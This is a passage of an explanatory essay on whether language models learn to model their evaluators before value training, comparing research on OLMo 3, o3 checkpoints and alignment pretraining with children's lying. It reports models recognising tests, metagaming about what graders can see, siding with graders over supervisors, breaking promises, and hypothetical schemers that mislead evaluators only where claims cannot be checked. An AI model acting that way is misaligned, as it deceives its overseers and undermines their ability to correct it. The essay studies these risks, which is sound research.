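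Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, tested whether OLMo 3 internally distinguishes evaluation from real use at four points in training, including the end of pretraining. They took 16 pairs of matched prompts from earlier research, one suggesting a real user and the other an evaluator, and averaged the difference in the model's internal activity across the pairs. They then checked whether the same difference separated questions in an honesty benchmark from real users' messages. It did in the base models, scoring above 0.7 at the best layer (one of the successive steps in which a model processes text). The separation became clearer after supervised fine-tuning and then stayed about the same.

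*Exploring out of context reasoning OOCR fine tuning in LLMs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that base models learn this distinction from research papers, articles and code that describe how developers build and test language models.

The base model may simply be separating two kinds of text. Benchmark questions differ from real messages in topic, style and length, and predicting text requires picking up such differences. Heidari and colleagues reduced this problem by deriving their measure from matched prompts, but they tested it on unmatched questions and messages. The measure also did worse than chance at several layers of the OLMo models. The result is good evidence that a base model contains the information, but weaker evidence that the model uses it to recognise that someone is testing it.

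Base models hardly ever mention being tested. Heidari and colleagues had another model read 3,000 responses at each stage and flag any that showed even weak signs of evaluation awareness.

| Stage of OLMo 3 | 7 billion parameters | 32 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 3.7% | 3.4% |
| After preference optimisation | 2.5% | 3.8% |
| Final reasoning model | 3.2% | 6.1% |

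In *Tracing Eval-Awareness Emergence Through Training of OLMo 3*, Bharadwaj and Kirk (2026) found a similar pattern with 444 harmful or otherwise adversarial requests. At the end of pretraining, about 1.2% of the model's written reasoning mentioned a possible test. Supervised fine-tuning raised the rate, preference optimisation lowered it sharply, and reinforcement learning raised it again, by about half on average.

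They traced much of the first increase to the example answers, which another model, DeepSeek-R1, had written. DeepSeek-R1 mentioned the possibility of a test in 21% of its answers to a set of safety-related prompts. OLMo 3 therefore learned to talk about tests partly by imitation, during training that was also meant to make it safe. It may have been able to recognise tests earlier, because a model can represent something without writing about it. In Heidari and colleagues' data, the internal measure barely predicted which prompts would lead a model to mention a test.

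Commercial models have shown larger increases. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that the rate at which Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being evaluated rose from 20% to 80% during training. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk from the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that Claude Opus 4.5 reached a similar rate despite a different training procedure.

The clearest case is an experimental run that Apollo Research and OpenAI described in September 2025. It was part of the reinforcement learning for OpenAI's o3 and was meant to improve capabilities. Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya examine it in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), on OpenAI's alignment research blog. On alignment tests, the share of responses that mentioned an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although the run included no training on such tasks. On capability tests,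 the share stayed at zero, so the model had not simply begun to mention alignment tests everywhere.

In o3, evaluation awareness grew during a training run that came after pretraining but before any training focused on safety or alignment, and so before most of the value training. This counts against the idea that pretraining supplies the whole ability, unless the model could already recognise the tests and only became more likely to write that it was being tested.

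### Adjusting behaviour to what a judge rewards

The third ability matters most for honesty, because a model that recognises a test may still answer as it otherwise would. The worry is that a model will behave well only where it expects a reward, and so appear to share its developers' aims when it does not.

Schoen and Nitishinskaya use the term metagaming for reasoning about rewards or oversight that the task does not mention. In one example, the instructions prohibited using code for calculations, and the model reasoned about whether anyone could see that it had used code. Such reasoning became more common during the o3 run, on tests of both capability and alignment. It did not always change the model's behavior. In one test, the model wrote more and more about what might be rewarded, but misbehaved about as often at the end of the run as at the start.

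To measure behaviour directly, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, changed what models believed about their grader, the system that scores their answers. They trained two copies of a model on different sets of invented articles and textbooks. In one set, graders reward one programming style and another authority, such as the user or OpenAI's leadership, prefers a different style. In the other set, the two preferences are swapped. If the model tries to please the grader, each copy should write code in the style it was taught that graders reward.

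The researchers applied this method to checkpoints from a capabilities-focused o3 run without safety training. The models sided with the grader more as the run went on, while their response to the other authorities changed much less. A similar shift appeared in a test of honesty, in which the model promises a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then finds that it cannot finish the task without the tool. Whether a late checkpoint kept its promise depended heavily on whether it had learned that graders reward honesty or that they reward finishing the task, but this made little difference for an early checkpoint.

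Højmark and colleagues checked their method on a model that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to exploit flaws in its grading. For one programming feature, the gap between the trained model's two copies was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model, so the method seems to detect a real tendency to follow the grader.

Neither team tested a base model. The early checkpoint's small response suggests that the tendency to please a grader comes mainly from reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for pleasing the grader. That would not be surprising, since pretraining rewards a model only for predicting the next piece of text. But the early checkpoint may have understood the grader's preferences from the articles just as well as the late one did, and not acted on them. As with children who peek and then confess, the behaviour alone does not show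 whether the model was unable to mislead or not inclined to.

### Continuing a liar's lines

A base model's inclinations are even harder to determine, because its behaviour depends on the text it is continuing. If a detective story stops just as a thief begins to answer an inspector, a good continuation may need a lie that fits everything the inspector has seen. To write that lie, the model has to represent what the inspector knows. If the story stops as an honest witness begins to answer, the same model will probably write a truthful reply.

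When a base model writes a scene in which a thief lies to an inspector, the lie belongs to the thief. Lying requires an intention to mislead, and the model need not have one. It is predicting what such a character would say, just as it would predict the inspector's next question. A convincing lie from a base model therefore shows that it can model a listener, but not that it has aims of its own that the lie would serve.

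The same caution applies when the character is an AI. If a prompt begins "You are an AI assistant", a base model continues it based on how AI assistants are portrayed in its training text. Some of that text is science fiction about machines that deceive their makers, and some is research on how real systems might do so. If the model writes an assistant that pretends to comply, it may be repeating a familiar plot.

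### Values in the pretraining text

If a base model's concept of an AI assistant comes from its training text, developers can change that concept before value training begins. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch and varied the text about AI in their training data. For one model, they removed most of this text. For two others, they added millions of invented documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems behaved either well or badly in difficult situations.

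They then gave the base models questions with two possible actions, only one of which followed the developers' intentions. In one question, an AI designing its successor can either make it follow the official specification or make it loyal to the AI's own values while evaluators believe it follows the specification. The questions came from two groups of sources, and the invented documents covered situations from only the first group.

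| Training text | Bad choices, situations covered by the documents | Bad choices, other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

A model that ignored the content of the questions would choose the bad option half the time, so the 45% for ordinary text is not evidence of a strong tendency to deceive. The bottom row is more striking, because the good examples worked as well in situations the documents had not covered. However, choosing between two written options is easier than behaving well in a long task, and the questions shared the documents' general themes.

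The effect of the good examples survived later training. After all the models had gone through the same fine-tuning and preference optimisation, the researchers instructed them to be helpful, harmless and honest. The model trained on text about well-behaved AI chose badly 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the one trained on ordinary text. The effect of the bad examples did not last, and the model trained on them also chose badly less often than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for later training to correct.

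These results make the order of abilities and values less clear than the contrast with children implies. Developers can put examples of good conduct into the pretraining text, so that a model learns from them while it learns to follow other people's beliefs. They can also add the examples late, since Tice and colleagues got most of the benefit by adding the documents only in the last tenth of base-model training. Even without such documents, ordinary pretraining text influences how a model predicts an AI will behave before value training begins, since removing most of the text about AI lowered the rate of bad choices from 45% to 31%.

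## Whether the order of abilities and values matters

Optimists about value training can point to children, most of whom grow up fairly honest after years of correction by adults who cannot see into their heads. One objection is that adults start correcting children before children are any good at deceiving them, whereas a language model may understand its judges from the start. In steps, the objection is:

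1. Children's first attempts at deception are clumsy.
2. Adults catch some of these attempts and respond to them.
3. Honest habits therefore form while the child cannot yet satisfy adults by appearance alone.
4. A model that already understands its evaluators can earn their approval without acquiring the values they intend.
5. A child's upbringing is therefore poor evidence that value training will work.

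Experiments support the claim that early deception is clumsy, since most two- and three-year-olds who deny peeking then name the toy. Adults certainly catch some lies, although nobody has measured how many they catch at home. No experiment has tested whether honest habits form *because* deception is still difficult. Children might become just as honest if they could lie well from the beginning.

The claim about models has two parts. The first is that a base model represents its evaluators. Experiments can test this, and the results so far are mixed. The second is that a model could earn approval without having the intended values. This follows from how training works, because if evaluators see only answers, two models that give the same answers earn the same reward, whatever produced those answers. How often training leads to such a model is a separate empirical question.

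The conclusion is a judgement about an analogy. Even if it is right, it removes only one reason for optimism, because value training could work on models for reasons unrelated to children.

### The case for learning from childhood

In *Shard Theory*, a series of essays, Pope, Turner and colleagues (2022) argue that alignment researchers should study how people come to have values. One of the essays, which the LessWrong Curated Podcast (2022) also released as audio, argues that researchers often choose a problem without evidence that solving it would help, such as how to build an AI that maximises the number of diamonds in the world. People, by contrast, do acquire values, so the way they do it is evidence. In an interview with AXRP (2023), a podcast on AI risk, Quintin Pope discussed shard theory's focus on what AI training has in common with a person's learning within one lifetime.

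A value is an influence on decisions that becomes active in certain situations, according to *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary by the Center for Human-Compatible AI, where Alex Turner then worked. Pope and Turner call these influences shards. When a friend smiles, for example, the brain's reward system strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to tell a joke. Repeated often enough, this produces a lasting tendency to seek out friends.

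Suppose a girl breaks a cup and admits it, and her father thanks her. If she was thinking "Dad should know", his thanks make her a little more inclined to tell people what they should know. If she was thinking "Dad has seen the pieces, so I'd better say", his thanks make her more inclined to work out what Dad has seen. A two-year-old may be incapable of the second thought, but a model that already represents its evaluators could be capable of something like it when value training begins. Shard theory offers both a reason to take childhood seriously and an explanation of why order might matter.

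The theory may leave out part of how children learn. In the essay *Shard Theory*, ErisApprentice (2024) compares it with research in psychology and argues that it resembles conditioning but neglects top-down influences that could make values less tied to particular situations. A plausible example is a rule stated by an adult. A child who has heard that lying is wrong could apply the rule in situations where nobody has ever rewarded honesty. But hearing the rule is often not enough, since many children who know it still lie about peeking.

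### Learning to please the judge

In *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI*, Ajeya Cotra describes a model that learns to please the people who rate its work instead of sharing their aims. An imaginary company trains the model, called Alex, first to predict text and video, then to imitate people working at a computer, and finally through reinforcement learning, with people rating much of its work. Cotra assumes that the company is racing to build the most capable model it can and takes only obvious precautions.

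Much depends on Alex's situational awareness, which includes knowing what it is, who has power over it and how its actions affect them. Cotra thinks dogs have some of this awareness, because they seem to know that they are less likely to get into trouble for stealing food when nobody is looking. Schoolchildren understand more than this about their teachers. Cotra expects that by the end of training Alex will resemble a university student who knows exactly how a professor's politics affect the marking.

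She expects such a model to "play the training game", meaning that it does whatever earns the most reward, even if that means deceiving its evaluators. Deception earns more reward whenever the evaluators are wrong. For example, if the Catholic Church had trained Alex in the 1400s, Alex would have earned more by keeping quiet about the Earth going round the Sun. Penalising the lies that evaluators discover would still leave an incentive to tell lies they cannot discover. The skilful liars at the punitive West African school may be a human example of this.

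In the essay's *Appendices*, Cotra considers an argument against her own view that draws on a comparison with childhood. Adults teach children not to steal while the children are still bad at it and easy to catch. Most children grow up with an aversion to theft that holds even when they could get away with it. A model might likewise acquire an aversion to deception early in training, while its evaluators can still detect it.

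Cotra doubts that training would instil a distaste for trickery in particular, because curiosity or a dislike of sameness might raise the model's scores just as much at that stage. Even if it did, she doubts that the distaste would survive steady rewards for deception. This second objection has little to do with order, since such rewards might wear down a child's honesty too, as the ten-day hiding game suggests.

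Her other objection, about order, is that she thinks a pretrained model shouldn't be pictured as an impressionable child. Its training data may include many papers on how developers train and reward models, so it might start maximising reward almost at once. The experiments on OpenAI's o3 support the direction of this prediction more than its speed, since the model came to side with its grader only as reinforcement learning went on.

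### Which comes first, aims or awareness

Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, examines the order of learning in his talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?* He calls a model deceptively aligned if it behaves well in training only so that it can pursue some other aim later. He borrows Cotra's comparison with a child who has inherited a company and must choose someone to run it. A saint wants to help the child, a sycophant wants the child to be pleased, and a schemer wants control of the company. A deceptively aligned model is a schemer, but a model that is only a sycophant can also play the training game.

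Hubinger supposes that a model first picks up rough aims that tend to go with good scores. In one experiment, researchers trained an agent to collect a gold coin, but it learned to head for the right-hand edge of the screen because the coin was always there. More varied training can expose and correct such a mistake. If the model's aims become accurate before it understands that it is in training, deception would not improve its score, so training would not reinforce it.

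If the understanding comes first, the model represents what its trainers want more accurately than its own aims reflect it. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a model's parameters in small steps to improve its score, can then raise the score in two ways. It can redirect the model towards what the trainers want, which takes many adjustments because that target is hard to specify exactly. It can also keep the rough aim and extend it into the future. A model that aims to collect coins for ever has reason to do exactly what its trainers want for now, so its score improves immediately. Its score then no longer depends on its aim, so training stops correcting the aim.

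Hubinger thinks it very unlikely that a model will develop accurate aims first when the task is complicated. Most early improvement comes from learning about the world, and developers use far more computing power for pretraining than for later stages. Children are in nearly the opposite position, because adults begin correcting children's behaviour years before the children can reason well about what adults think.

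This argument assumes that the path a model takes through training affects the final model, which Hubinger calls high path dependence. As evidence for it, he cites an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned copies of one language model on the same data and the copies sometimes generalised very differently. As evidence against it, he cites models that get an arithmetic task wrong for a long time and then settle on exactly the right method, whatever happened earlier in training.

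Hubinger leans slightly towards low path dependence, under which similar training leads to the same result by any route. Order would then matter little, but he would still worry about deception. Many long-term aims would lead a model to play along with its training, and few aims match what the trainers want, so a deceptive model may be simpler for training to find. The extra reasoning a deceptive model has to do each time it acts counts against this. Anyone counting on early moral lessons to protect a model, however, needs high path dependence, because without it those lessons would make no lasting difference.

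In *Scheming AIs* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith puts the chance that a model would be a schemer at about 25%. A schemer performs well in training largely as part of a strategy to gain power later, for itself or for other AIs. Carlsmith assumes that the model is somewhat more capable than people, pursues goals coherently and understands its situation. He also assumes that its developers used ordinary pretraining followed by reinforcement learning from human feedback on long, varied, real-world tasks.

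The figure is a personal judgement. It also leaves out models that fake good values just to earn the next reward, so it is not an estimate of how often value training fails. Scheming requires both an understanding of training and a goal that extends beyond the current task, so understanding its evaluators early does not by itself make a model a schemer. The goal could form before or after the understanding.

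### Honesty as the easiest value to learn

In his 2023 post *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default*, David Wheaton draws the opposite conclusion from the order of abilities and values. He argues that by predicting human writing, a model learns what people mean by following directions and behaving ethically before it has any long-term goal of its own. Value training then only has to direct the model towards an idea it already has. Wheaton thinks the dangerous case is a model that acquires its own goal before it learns what its developers want.

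The model's idea of good conduct need not be accurate. A model that tries to be honest but misunderstands honesty has no separate goal to hide. Evaluators will mark down its errors, and training will improve its understanding. Wheaton also sees nothing in pretraining that would push a model towards long-term goals, since pretraining scores each predicted word separately. He expects developers to begin later training with short tasks, which should give the model time to adopt the right goal before it acquires a long-term one.

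The same reasoning applies to honesty. A two-year-old has to learn what honesty is while learning to practise it, but a base model has already been trained on many descriptions of honest and dishonest people. It is therefore better able than the child to understand the lesson, and also to get round it. The experiment by Tice and colleagues somewhat supports this reply, because models pretrained on text about well-behaved AI still made better choices after later training.

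However, pretraining also teaches a model what *seems* honest to a particular audience. A model that aims to seem honest would answer most questions the same way as an honest one, but it will score higher wherever an evaluator mistakes a true answer for a false one. Cotra argues that honesty can at best get as much reward as playing the training game, and only if deception never increases reward in any training task. She accepts that training could still produce an honest model if honesty got almost as much reward and were easier to learn. But she expects honesty to get much less, because human evaluators have large blind spots. The disagreement is therefore partly about how often evaluators reward the wrong answer, which developers could measure on questions where they know the truth.

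Hubinger accepts part of Wheaton's case. He guesses, without great confidence, that pretraining alone will not produce a deceptive model, because predicting text is a simple aim. He is more worried about later training, when the aim may be something like winning human approval, which is harder to learn exactly.

Wheaton's estimate also leaves out models that pursue reward directly. Even if he is right about deceptive alignment, value training could still produce models that tell evaluators what they want to hear. The fourth step of the argument requires only this kind of sycophancy, so his reply does not refute it.

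### Understanding without a motive

Knowing what someone believes is not a reason to deceive them. Many children who pass false-belief tests still admit to peeking. A model that can predict its evaluators may likewise have no inclination to mislead them. Knowing what listeners believe also helps an honest speaker avoid misleading them by accident.

*A dialogue on deceptive alignment risks* presents the disagreement as a conversation between two invented characters. The Skeptic puts the chance of deceptive alignment between 0.1% and 1%, and the Advocate puts it at 40%. The Advocate points out that people often misrepresent their motives when others are choosing between them, as job seekers and politicians do. Wanting the job is enough to lead a job seeker to do this, even without a wish to deceive anyone.

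This comparison assumes that a model already has a goal, as a job seeker does. Cotra's account doesn't need that assumption. If a model gives varied answers and evaluators prefer the misleading ones, reinforcement learning will make misleading answers more common, even if the model had no goal that they served. A model that understands its evaluators can find such answers more easily, but they become a habit because they are rewarded. The children in the ten-day game wanted treats all along, and most began to deceive only after losing several by being honest.

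The reply is still right that understanding can increase without misconduct increasing, as happened in the o3 test, where the model reasoned more about rewards but did not misbehave more. A developer who finds that a model understands its evaluators has therefore found an ability that could make deception easier, and needs other tests to learn how the model uses it.

### Learning honesty after learning to lie

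Children are still learning honesty after they learn to lie well. Moral stories and promises can make children more honest even when they are old enough to keep a lie consistent. An adult's lie also seemed to affect older children more than younger ones, so adults may have more influence over skilled liars than over beginners. If adults can teach honesty to children who already know how to deceive them, training a model's values could still be useful even though its understanding comes first.

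But the older children in these experiments had all gone through years of lying clumsily first. Later lessons may work only because they build on earlier ones, and nobody has studied children who could lie well from the start. A child who has just heard the Washington story may also confess only because they expect praise, and a model playing the training game would respond the same way.

Older children also usually know less than the adults around them. Cotra expects advanced models to learn things that none of their evaluators know, which would make some of their lies much harder to detect than a ten-year-old's.

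Adults may also stay honest for reasons that have little to do with what they learned as small children. The 2025 abstract *Alignment is social* says that a basic problem of human societies is getting self-interested people to act for the good of others, and criticises alignment research for concentrating on individual preferences. In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues observe that social norms and institutions do not yet constrain AI systems.

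If colleagues, courts and the fear of a bad reputation help to keep adults honest, early habits explain less of their honesty. This weakens the argument's claim about how honest habits form. It does not make childhood a better guide to value training, because a model would then lack both the early practice and these social pressures.

### If adults can only check the facts

Correction can teach honesty only if adults respond differently to lies than to true statements. Adults who only watch a child answer can barely tell the two apart. If they scolded every child they disbelieved, a liar would be only about 9 percentage points more likely to be scolded than an honest child, so the scolding would teach children very little about honesty.

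Asking what the toy is works much better than watching. Suppose again that 5% of honest children name the toy by luck. An adult who scolded every child who named it would scold 76% of the liars under four, 71 points more than the share of honest children scolded. At six or seven the difference would be 45 points. Asking catches no more liars of that age than watching does, but it leads to far fewer false accusations.

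Adults therefore seem able to teach honesty mainly where they can check what a child says, and the argument from order needs different steps:

1. Adults catch children's lies mostly by comparing what a child says with something they know or can find out.
2. Young children are bad at judging what an adult can check, so adults catch them in lies that they expected to work. This gives children a reason to be honest even when a lie looks safe.
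3. A model that can tell which of its claims an evaluator can check could be honest about those, mislead the evaluator about the rest, and lose no approval.
4. Childhood is therefore a poor guide to value training wherever evaluators cannot check a model's claims and the model can tell that they cannot.

This version requires a model to understand only what its evaluators can verify, rather than everything about them. It also applies to fewer situations, because developers can check many claims by running a program or going through a proof. The effect on children has the least evidence. Experiments show that young children give themselves away, but not that getting caught unexpectedly makes them more honest in general.

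Developers could try to hide from a model what they will check. Cotra describes staging opportunities to cheat and penalising the model for taking them. She agrees that this would probably make the model more cautious, even about some real opportunities, because it could not always tell them from traps. The model would then be a little like a three-year-old who does not know what her mother saw. But Cotra doubts that the uncertainty would last. If a model finds a security flaw that depends on knowledge no human has, it can be fairly sure that nobody planted it as a test.

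She also considers using evaluators who know more than the person the model is talking to, such as older pupils who judge what the model tells younger ones. The model might learn that someone better informed could always be checking. Or it might learn to tailor its answers to the best-informed evaluators available, and mislead only when they would be fooled too.

Checks also depend on the evaluator having the facts right. An evaluator who is sure of something false will mark down a truthful model, just as a parent who has miscounted the biscuits will punish a truthful child. A model that can work out the evaluator's false belief and repeat it will then score higher than one that tells the truth.
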